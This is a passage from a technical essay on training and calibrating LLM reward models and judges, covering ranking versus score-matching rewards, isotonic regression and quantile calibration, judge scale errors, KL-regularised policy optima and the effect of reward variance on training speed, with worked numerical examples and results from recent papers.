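Another setting in the paper is closer to a rank penalty, because the pairs already have trusted preference labels and the teacher only adds to them. Using the teacher's gap as a margin raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.8% to 78.6% with GPT-4o and 79.9% with Qwen3-14B. However, the experiment keeps only the pairs on which the teacher agrees with the labels, so it doesn't test what happens when the reference contradicts the model's own data, which is where a rank penalty matters most. It is also unclear whether the baseline used the same filter.

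Score matching can also train a policy directly. Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, minimise

$$\left(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi_0(y_2|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)\,\pi_0(y_1|x)}\right)^2$$

where $r^*$ is an existing reward model, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is its starting point and $\beta$ sets how cheaply the policy can move away from it. Their aim is to prevent score inflation in the policy's implied rewards by giving it finite targets.

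The reference's scale now determines how far the policy moves. Doubling every reference score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. This dependence on scale is reasonable for a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose score gaps are log-odds of preference. For the judge in the five-answer example, the gap of 6.5 between D and E would raise the policy's log-odds of D over E by 65 at $\beta=0.1$, and by 650 if the judge rated out of 100.

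### A ranking reward for judging paintings

The nearest thing to training on an ordering alone comes from image scoring. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert judged one category of painting twice, once by rating each work from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. The order of the two tasks varied. The experts agreed more when they compared pairs. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

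Comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores. Two statistical methods fitted to the same comparisons produced almost identical orderings (Spearman's rho of 0.999), but their scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore fixed the scale using a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these anchors, the average difference fell to 0.16.

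The expert judgments serve only as the benchmark. To produce training data, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B compared about 3,000 unlabelled paintings. It compared every pair in a pool of 50, then each remaining painting with ten from the pool. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, turned the results into a ranking, and a fixed curve mapped the ratings to scores from 1 to 5. The same model then learned to score paintings one at a time. The reference ordering therefore comes from the model being trained, which produced it through the easier task of comparing pairs.

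During training, the model scores each painting six times. Suppose one of those scores for painting $i$ is $s_i$, and the average score for another painting $z$ in the batch is $\bar s_z$. Apart from a tiny constant, the method computes

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i-\bar s_z}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_z^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of the model's own repeated scores. The reward is $\sqrt p$ if the reference ranks $i$ above $z$, and $\sqrt{1-p}$ if it ranks $i$ below. Like a rank penalty on standardised scores, this reward ignores shifts and stretches, though the model can also increase it by scoring each painting more consistently.

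The table compares several sources for the ordering under this kind of reward. The last column gives agreement with the benchmark built from expert judgments.

| Source of the ordering | Spearman's rho with experts |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.504 |
| The model's ratings of single paintings | 0.557 |
| Majority vote over repeated comparisons | 0.628 |
| Elo ranking, all pairs weighted equally | 0.660 |
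| Elo ranking, pairs weighted by score gap | 0.709 |

The model learned much from an ordering, and comparisons were a better source for that ordering than ratings. Since the benchmark also relies on Elo ratings, the paper checks the results against the plain average of the experts' ratings. On that measure, rho was 0.461 for the untrained model, 0.534 for the majority vote and 0.621 for the weighted Elo ranking, so the advantage remains.

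The best result, 0.709, uses the size of the reference's gaps as well as its order, because it gives less weight to pairs with small gaps. Without that weighting, the result is 0.660. However, the gaps come from records of wins and losses, so they mostly reflect how clearly one painting beats another. This makes them closer to the consistency weights that suit near-ties than to a judge's arbitrary spacing. The paper doesn't test regressing on the Elo scores directly, so it doesn't show whether ranking works better than score matching with the same reference.

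Surprisingly, the scores also became better calibrated. The untrained model's average score was 4.48, while the benchmark average was 2.95. After training on the weighted Elo ranking, the model's average was 2.84, and its mean absolute error had fallen from 1.54 to 0.84. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the reward, so the reward cannot have taught the model the right level. The model probably had to spread its scores out to separate the paintings, and the only room was below 4.48. The benchmark deliberately includes good, medium and poor paintings, so its average is close to the middle of the scale. With a collection of mostly good paintings, the same training could have made calibration worse. The majority-vote version left the average at 4.27, so a ranking reward doesn't reliably bring the model's average close to the benchmark's.

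### Letting comparisons overrule scores

A teacher model's scores often contradict its own comparisons. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TrustRoboReward*, which trains reward models to rate robots' progress in videos from 1 to 5. The teacher, GPT-5-mini, supplied both scores and comparisons for the training data. In about 20% of the pairs, the item that won the comparison had the lower score.

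The method keeps the comparisons and edits the scores. It orders the items from worst to best according to the comparisons, then uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing sequence closest to the original scores in squared distance. Suppose the scores in comparison order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average of 2.5 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

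If the comparisons are correct, this editing brings the scores closer to the truth. The true scores $g$ then form a non-decreasing sequence themselves, and moving from the original scores $s$ to the nearest such sequence $\hat s$ guarantees, before rounding, that

$$\lVert\hat s-g\rVert^2\le\lVert s-g\rVert^2-\lVert\hat s-s\rVert^2$$

If a comparison is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method can replace two correct scores with a worse average. The edited scores also lose information. They no longer reverse any pair, but the two items now tie at 3 even though the comparison had a winner.

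Wang and colleagues tested the method on 7,030 human-labelled examples. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Consistency measures how often the model's scores agree with its own comparisons.

| Training data | Average score error | Comparison accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original scores and comparisons | 1.07 | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Scores that needed editing left out | 1.10 | 80.7% | 67.1% |
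| The same, then reinforcement learning on the edited scores | 1.02 | 81.4% | 71.9% |

Consistency improves substantially, and the final model is more consistent than its teacher (68.1%). Accuracy improves only slightly, and the cause is unclear because the last row adds both edited scores and reinforcement learning. No arm applies reinforcement learning to the unedited scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the combined accuracy measure by 0.25 points out of 100 over training on the original data.

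In this method the reference supplies both an order and scores, and the order takes precedence when they conflict. A developer could use the method to prepare scores that respect a trusted ranking. A rank penalty needs only the comparisons, so it avoids the conflict without editing any scores.

### Separate rewards for ranking and calibration

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a judge for Indian languages with distinct rewards for order and scale. The judge reads two answers, writes out its reasoning, gives each answer a helpfulness score, and states which answer is better and by how much. Its reward is

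$$4\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{correct winner}\}-1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r)-0.6\,\big[H_1(d_1)+H_1(d_2)\big]$$

with extra deductions for contradictory or unreadable verdicts. Here $d_r$ is the error in the stated preference, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors in the two helpfulness scores. $H_\delta$ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of an error up to $\delta$ and in a straight line beyond it. A verdict that names the right winner but misses all three numbers by one point earns 2.8 instead of 4.

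The calibration terms mattered because the ranking term often gave the judge nothing to learn from. This kind of reinforcement learning samples several verdicts on the same pair and learns from the differences in their rewards. In 78% of cases, every sample named the same winner, so the all-or-nothing ranking term was identical for all of them. The calibration terms still separated better verdicts from worse ones. A smoothed reward for order, such as the one for judging paintings, does not lose its signal in this way.

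Order and scale were also partly separable. The judge used some preference strengths too often and others too rarely. Adding a term to correct this reduced the distance between the judge's distribution and the target's from 0.327 to 0.083 without lowering accuracy.

The finished judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, while a judge about nine times its size, with 235 billion parameters, scored 87.3%. Raj and colleagues report no version without the ranking term or without the calibration terms, so this result can't be attributed to either. Gemini Flash supplied the preference labels for the Indian-language data, which made up 72% of the training examples. For those examples, the reference supplied both the order and the numbers.

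### The case for squared error

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, argue directly against building a reward from rank correlation. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, but a correlation describes a whole set of predictions. Squared error can be computed for each answer, and they prove that minimizing it also gives the best possible Pearson (linear) correlation.

The proof is short. Let $y$ be the true rating, $\hat y$ the prediction, and $\mu$ the expected rating given everything the model knows about the answer. The part of $y$ that the model can't predict is uncorrelated with $\hat y$, so

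$$\operatorname{corr}(\hat y,y)=\operatorname{corr}(\hat y,\mu)\cdot\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\mu)}{\operatorname{sd}(y)}$$

The last factor doesn't depend on the prediction. The correlation is therefore highest when $\hat y$ is $\mu$, or $\mu$ multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. Predicting $\mu$ itself also minimises the squared error. In practice, $\hat y$ is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities.

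The proof doesn't extend to Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. Suppose every rater gives answer F a 3, while 35% of raters give answer G a 5 and the rest give it a 2. G has the higher expected rating, 3.05 against 3, so minimizing squared error ranks G first. But if two raters score the answers independently, G beats F only 35% of the time, so ranking F first produces more concordant pairs and a higher tau.

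The best ordering for Spearman's rho also puts F above G if most ratings are near the middle. The same proof, applied to ranks, shows that this ordering follows the expected rank. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of all ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A rating of 2 is at the 20th percentile, a 3 at the 50th and a 5 at the 95th. F's expected percentile is 50, and G's is 46.

The same ordering is best under all three measures if the ratings of every answer scatter around its mean in the same way. This is roughly true of many answers in the middle of a scale, but not of answers that divide opinion or answers near the ends of the scale, where ratings can only err in one direction.

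Zhang and colleagues report all three measures. For three models, they report them before and after replacing the single rating the model generates with its expected rating, which requires no retraining.

| Model | Output | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 7B | single rating | 0.591 | 0.576 | 0.493 |
| | expected rating | 0.607 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| Mistral 7B | single rating | 0.512 | 0.498 | 0.426 |
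| | expected rating | 0.521 | 0.508 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3 8B | single rating | 0.436 | 0.474 | 0.403 |
| | expected rating | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.395 |

In every case, Pearson and Spearman rose and Kendall's tau fell. I wouldn't conclude from the fall in tau that the ordering became worse. Expected ratings almost never tie, while true ratings often do, and the usual tie-corrected version of tau penalises that mismatch. If the true ratings were spread evenly over five values, a judge with a perfect ordering but no ties could reach a tau of only 0.89.

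Training with squared error on the expected rating improved all three correlations. For Mistral 7B, Pearson rose from 0.632 to 0.679, Spearman from 0.622 to 0.662 and Kendall from 0.498 to 0.530. A reward for exactly correct ratings reached only 0.641, 0.627 and 0.503. Squared error on the single written rating did no better than the exact-match reward, so the gain depended on using the expected rating. These results make squared error a strong choice when the target ratings are good. But no ranking reward was tested, so the results don't show that squared error is better than a ranking reward.

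A reference with the wrong scale is a harder case. If its ratings are a stretched and shifted version of the true ones, squared error still leads to the best Pearson correlation with the truth. If the spacing between ratings is distorted, it may not, and even the order of the averages can change. In the example, a judge that reported the square of each rating would put G first, with an average of 11.4 against 9 for F, while a judge that reported the logarithm would put F first, with 1.10 against 1.01 for G. Both judges order individual ratings identically. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on well-calibrated ratings.

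Experiments on paintings show that a poor scale can lower a model's Pearson correlation without changing its rank correlation much. When Zhao and colleagues halved the number of anchors used to map Elo ratings to scores, the trained model's Pearson correlation fell from 0.695 to 0.565, while Spearman's rho stayed at about 0.70.

A correlation such as Kendall's tau can also be turned into a per-answer reward. Kendall's tau is an average over pairs, so each answer's reward can be the fraction of its pairs with other answers in the batch that are concordant. The reward for judging paintings is a smoothed version of this. A reward model that outputs a number directly doesn't need per-answer rewards, because gradient descent can minimise a loss that depends on several answers at once.

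### An experiment with four arms

A direct test would be to fit the same reward model to the same human choices four times, changing only which information from a judge it uses. The judge scores several answers to each of a second set of prompts. For a pair in which the judge scores answer $i$ above answer $j$, let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the model's rewards, $\Delta q$ the difference between the judge's scores, and $\Delta z$ the difference between the model's rewards after standardising them within the prompt.

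| Arm | Penalty for each pair | Taken from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | none | nothing |
| Score matching | $\lambda(\Delta r-c\,\Delta q)^2$ | score gaps |
| Reference-labelled pairs | $\lambda\log(1+e^{-\Delta r})$ | order |
| Scale-free rank penalty | $\lambda\log(1+e^{-\Delta z/\nu})$ | order |

Tuning the factor $c$ on held-out human choices corrects a simple mismatch of units, which makes the comparison fair to score matching. The last two arms use the same log-loss, so they differ only in the standardisation and the smoothing width. All three arms with a reference should use the same pairs, including those where the judge and the raters disagree.

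The experiment should also distort the judge's scale, for example by stretching the top in one version and the bottom in another. Only the score-matching arm needs retraining, because the distortions don't change the judge's order. Another run with a tenth of the human choices would show whether the reference matters more when the model's own data are scarce.

Accuracy on new human choices would measure only the ordering, while the Bradley-Terry log-loss on the same choices would also measure the size of the gaps between scores. With 10,000 test pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is just under half a percentage point, small enough to detect gains like those in *RM-Distiller*.

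The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Five penalty weights, three values each of $c$ and $\nu$, three versions of the judge's scale and three random seeds come to about 200 runs. Zhou and colleagues trained their model in about 3 GPU-hours, so the total would probably be roughly 600 GPU-hours, or somewhat more with several answers per prompt.

If score matching works better even with a distorted scale, there is little reason to borrow only the order. If it works better only with the original scale, the choice depends on how much the developer trusts the spacing of the judge's scores. The scale-free penalty also has to outperform reference-labelled pairs, which are simpler and already in common use. Its most likely advantage is a lower log-loss at the same accuracy, because training on reference labels widens score gaps that are already in the right order. If the two methods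 perform equally on both measures, developers may as well add the judge's labels to their preference data.

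## Giving the model its own scale afterwards

A rank penalty takes only an ordering from the reference, so the model must get its scale from its own labelled data, either during training or in a separate calibration step afterwards. Henderson's method needs no separate calibration step, because the training loss on the internal outcomes determines the zero point and spacing of the predictions.

Choices between two answers determine how far apart a Bradley-Terry reward model's rewards should be, but not their absolute level. A rank penalty tends to inflate these gaps. The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every reward by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the log-loss on new human choices. This preserves the order, but it can't fully undo the penalty. Suppose the reference labels every pair and has the same total weight as the raters ($\lambda=1$). A pair on which 60% of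 raters agree with the reference gets a predicted preference of 80%, and a pair on which 90% agree gets 95%. Correcting the first prediction takes a $T$ of 3.4 and correcting the second takes 1.3, so no single $T$ corrects both. If only 40% agree, the model predicts 70%, and no positive $T$ brings that below 50%.

For absolute levels, the developer needs human ratings of single answers and a function that converts rewards into ratings.

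### Isotonic regression on five answers

Isotonic regression, which TrustRoboReward used to edit a teacher's scores, can also convert rewards $s_i$ into ratings. It picks the non-decreasing function $g$ that comes closest to the human ratings $h_i$:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_i\big(h_i-g(s_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose the reward model has adopted the judge's ordering of the five answers, and people then rate the answers out of ten. From the lowest reward to the highest (E, D, C, B, A), the ratings are 2, 7, 8, 3 and 9. The algorithm, called pool-adjacent-violators, moves up the list and averages neighbours whenever a rating falls below the one before it. The first three ratings rise, so they stay. B's 3 is below C's 8, so both become 5.5. That is now below D's 7, so the algorithm pools all three answers and gives each the average, 6. A's 9 is higher than 6 and needs no change:

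$$2,\,7,\,8,\,3,\,9\ \longrightarrow\ 2,\,7,\,5.5,\,5.5,\,9\ \longrightarrow\ 2,\,6,\,6,\,6,\,9$$

The average is still 5.8, because pooling never changes the total. A new answer with a reward between D's and B's gets a 6. Any reward above A's gets a 9, because the data contain no higher ratings.

The three pooled answers now have the same calibrated score, although their original rewards differ. A developer should therefore keep the original rewards for ranking and use the calibrated scores only where the level matters.

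The example also shows that calibration can't repair a wrong ordering. People consider B one of the worst answers, but the reward model ranks it second. A non-decreasing function can't move B below C and D, so it gives B twice the rating people gave it and lowers the other two.

Quantile matching is an alternative that uses only the two distributions. It assigns the lowest human rating to the answer with the lowest reward, the next-lowest rating to the next answer, and so on.

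| Answer | Reward | Human rating | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 0.2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| D | -0.1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| E | -2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Quantile matching reproduces the spread of the human ratings exactly and creates no ties here, but its average error is 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for isotonic regression.

### Seventeen calibration methods

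*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on about 62,600 scores from four judges, across five datasets with human ratings on a five-point scale. It held out 30% of the data for testing. Fourteen of the methods improved significantly on the judges' raw scores. Isotonic regression cut the median error by 26%, from about 0.77 points to 0.57, and quantile matching cut it by 31%, to 0.53. Quantile matching also made the distribution of scores 28% more similar to that of the human ratings, while isotonic regression made it 9% less similar, because averaging pulls scores toward the middle.

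Calibration did not improve rank agreement with people. The median Spearman's rho stayed at 0.494, and the median tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties, stayed at 0.450. Subasic and colleagues explain that a non-decreasing function can't reorder items. It can still change both coefficients by creating ties. In the five-answer example, pooling raises tau-b from 0.6 to 0.84 because it turns both discordant pairs and one concordant pair into ties. Such effects evidently made little difference to the medians.

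Scale and ordering are therefore largely separate problems. A developer can choose a reference for its ordering alone and correct the scale later with little effort. But calibration probably won't fix a poor ordering, so a judge whose rho is 0.49 beforehand will probably have about the same rho afterwards.

### A judge that exaggerated an improvement

High rank agreement can hide a large error in scale. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026), one language model rewrote decompiled code for clarity. Such code is reconstructed from a compiled program and is usually hard to read. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated both versions from 1 to 5. A human volunteer who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs.

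| Overall usefulness | Raw output | Rewritten output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge and the volunteer mostly agreed on the order of the 40 versions (rho = 0.77), but the judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the volunteer's. Most of the difference came from the raw output, which the judge scored 1.7 points lower than the volunteer did.

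Rho can't detect this, because ranks stay the same when the gap between two groups grows. It can also be high when two raters agree only on which group is better. If both put every rewritten version above every raw one and otherwise order the versions at random, without ties, their expected rho is 0.75. A rho of 0.77 may therefore reflect little more than a shared view that rewriting helps.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one volunteer, who had no experience of reverse engineering and gave the same score only 25% of the time when four pairs were repeated. Asjad also hadn't registered the comparison in advance, and it is unclear whether the judge or the volunteer was closer to the truth. Still, the judge's gap was larger than the volunteer's on 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four qualities they rated. A developer who used this judge to decide whether rewriting was worthwhile could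 overestimate the benefit almost threefold.

### Reordering before calibration

A calibrator can correct the ordering if it uses more than the judge's score. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) first fit a flexible regression that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score and the answer's length. They then rank the answers by this prediction and fit isotonic regression to the ranks. The final score never decreases as the prediction rises, but an answer with a higher judge score can still receive a lower final score.

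Suppose the regression subtracts half a point for every 100 words. A 500-word answer that the judge scored 8 gets 5.5, and a 200-word answer that it scored 7 gets 6. The shorter answer now ranks higher, a reversal that isotonic regression on the judge's scores alone cannot produce.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and five policies, including one designed to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and the trusted labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the results show how well a cheap model can imitate an expensive one. The table gives the error in a policy's estimated average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order.

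| Method | Error | Policy pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Isotonic regression only | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Two stages, with length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

Isotonic regression removed nearly three quarters of the error but barely improved the ordering of policies. It could change that ordering only because policies are ranked by their average scores, and changing the spacing between scores can reorder the averages. Adding length improved the ordering further but slightly increased the error.

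The length correction depends on the quality of the trusted labels. If GPT-5 also favours long answers, the regression will learn to keep that preference. A developer who wants to remove a judge's length bias therefore needs labels from people who don't share it.

Calibration can also fail when the policy changes. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibrator on answers from one policy and tested it on the others. It worked for three of them, including a much larger model, but overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. The mix of labels in the calibration sample also matters. In a separate test on preference data with about 51% positive labels, fitting the calibrator to a sample with 30% or 70% positive labels lowered or raised its estimates by 0.14, respectively.

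### Uses that need the scale

An ordering is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. But a developer who sets a threshold, such as sending every answer below a 7 to a human reviewer, has to know which rewards correspond to a 7.

Lyu and Thompson (2026) show in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* that a judge's threshold can be far off. They compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and 7 meant usable without edits. Every configuration ordered answers better than chance, and 25 of them scored at least 60% on pairwise accuracy, with half credit for ties. But the share of answers they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers accepted 61.1%.

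Correcting the average score isn't enough. One configuration of GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but it overstated the share of acceptable answers by 17 percentage points because its scores were bunched near the threshold.

Isotonic regression on ratings has a related problem. In the five-answer example, people rated three answers 7 or higher, but only A's calibrated score reaches 7. The remedy is to calibrate to the decision, with a label of 1 for a rating of at least 7 and 0 for anything lower. From E to A the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and pooling turns them into 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. These are estimated probabilities that each answer is acceptable, and their average of 60% matches the three in five that people rated 7 or higher. An escalation rule can then use a probability, such as 90%, as its cutoff.

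Estimating average quality and summing several scores also require a calibrated scale. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rescales all judges' scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, weighting each judge by its predicted reliability. Judges can still use that range differently, so a lenient judge's 0.8 may describe a worse answer than a strict judge's 0.6.

Calibrating every judge to the same human ratings is more reliable. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of three judges on each of four medical scores. Absolute agreement between the judges improved significantly, but calibration narrowed the range of scores because it raised them while the maximum stayed at 5.

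To add rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, the developer has to decide how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. Calibration, or converting each reward to a quantile, gives the rewards usable units but does not determine that weighting.

### How many human ratings this takes

A few hundred ratings are often enough to fit the scale. When Subasic and colleagues updated methods as labels arrived, the median result after 100 labels was about 9% worse than the best point in the same run, and after 200 labels it was 5% to 6% worse. When they fitted methods all at once, ten times as much data reduced the error by only 4.3%.

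With few labels, a simple curve is safer than isotonic regression. In the threshold example, isotonic regression put A's chance of being acceptable at 100% based on one rating. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfits when the combined scores of several judges take only a few distinct values. The paper recommends beta calibration, a smooth curve with three parameters, with a penalty on large parameters. When labels are scarce, it instead uses Platt scaling, a logistic curve with two parameters. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that larger panels need more labels, both to fit a more complex calibrator and to check that the complexity helps.

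Estimating an average precisely can take more ratings than fitting the curve, and the number depends on how well the judge predicts people's ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers a judge that scores all $N$ answers while people rate a random $n$ of them. If $n^*$ human ratings would give the desired precision without a judge, rearranging the paper's variance formula gives

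$$n=\frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^*-1}{1-R^2}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores predict. With 2,000 judge scores and a target equivalent to 200 human ratings, an $R^2$ of 0.70 reduces the requirement to 65. Even with unlimited judge scores it can't fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, or 60.

Typical judges save far fewer ratings. If we treat the median rho of 0.494 as an ordinary correlation, $R^2$ is about 0.24 and the developer needs 155 ratings. The calibrated judges that Lyu and Thompson tested explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings, which would mean 185 ratings. Some of that variance is disagreement between workers that no judge could predict, but it still limits the savings. Calibration can remove a weak judge's average error, but people still have to do most of the rating.

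A calibration based on these labels may become inaccurate as the policy changes during training. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 new labels for each policy to check that the average difference between the trusted labels and the calibrated scores is still close to zero. A developer who relies on the level of the policy's rewards would have to keep repeating this check.

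## What a policy trained on the reward needs besides the ordering

An ordering is enough when a developer uses a reward model to choose among finished answers. Training a policy on the reward also depends on the gaps between rewards, because they affect how far and how fast the policy moves toward each answer.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In the calibration example, the reward model that has adopted the judge's ordering gives answers A to E rewards of 1.3, 0.9, 0.2, -0.1 and -2.5. If the policy writes each answer 20% of the time, the chance that A appears among four samples is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, so the developer keeps A 59% of the time, B 28%, C 10%, D 2% and E 0.2%. Any other rewards in the same order give the same percentages.

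Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that orders every pair as the true reward does, is always optimal for best-of-n. This is because it picks the same answer from every sample as the true reward would.

In best-of-n sampling, errors near the top of the ordering matter most. Reversing A and B changes the result whenever both appear among the four samples, which happens 31% of the time. Reversing C and D changes it only when both appear without A or B, which happens 8% of the time. Kendall's tau counts the two errors equally, so a developer who plans to use best-of-n should separately check how well the reward model orders the best answers.

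In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges pick among up to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions, and a stronger model graded the chosen answers. Compared with a single answer, picking from 4 raised the score by 7.8 points out of 100 on average, and picking from 40 raised it by 17.2.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point, called the base or reference policy. For each prompt, the objective is

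$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base policy and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from it. The best possible policy has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes it:

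$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\,e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

The reward gap therefore determines how strongly the optimum favours one answer over another. The table shows how replacing each reward $r$ with $e^r$, which keeps the order, changes the optimum at $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Base policy | Optimum for $r$ | Optimum for $e^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
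| A | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| D | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| E | 20% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The transformation makes the best answer much more likely but also nearly doubles the probability of the worst one. It widens the gap between A and B from 0.4 to 1.2 and shrinks the gap between D and E from 2.4 to 0.8. No choice of $\beta$ could do both, because a smaller $\beta$ strengthens the effect of every gap.

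Simpler changes of scale do less harm. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because $Z(x)$ cancels it, and a developer can correct for doubled rewards by doubling $\beta$. Without that correction, a rank penalty that widens the gaps between the reward model's scores weakens the KL penalty, which is another reason to standardise scores inside the rank penalty.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on A whatever the gaps are. But developers usually stop training long before the policy reaches that optimum, so the speed of training matters too.

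### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues study how reward variance affects this speed. For a given prompt, reward variance is the variance of the rewards of answers sampled from the policy, or equivalently half the average squared gap between two sampled answers:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The variance of the reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In the five-answer example, the variance is 1.76 when the policy writes each answer equally often. If the policy never writes E and splits its probability evenly among the other four, the variance falls to 0.31, because most of the original variance came from that one bad answer.

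A simplified policy with a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer shows why variance matters. If $V$ is the average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),\qquad \lVert\nabla V\rVert^2=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2\le\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]$$

With very small steps, gradient ascent raises the average reward at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The variance of the reward limits the gradient's length, so it also limits the initial rate of improvement. If all the likely answers get almost the same reward, the gradient is almost zero, even if their order is perfect.

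Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models that write one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the outer average is over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the reward used in training, and it holds however accurate the reward model is. The main step in the proof is to show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't recover quickly once training starts.

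A second theorem, for the simplified policy, compares two extreme reward models. The first is perfectly accurate but gives every answer nearly the same reward, and training on it can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly. The second gives one good answer a high reward and orders almost all the remaining pairs wrongly, yet training on it raises the true reward quickly. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models raise the true reward quickly and others slowly.

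### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five new reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. The last two rows of the table show the true reward and a perfectly accurate copy of it with low variance. On-policy accuracy is the share of pairs of the policy's own answers that a reward model orders correctly.

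| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Accurate copy with low variance | 0.111 | 100% |

The accurate copy raised the true reward much more slowly than the learned models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned model worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The average of the two had the highest correlation, 0.94.

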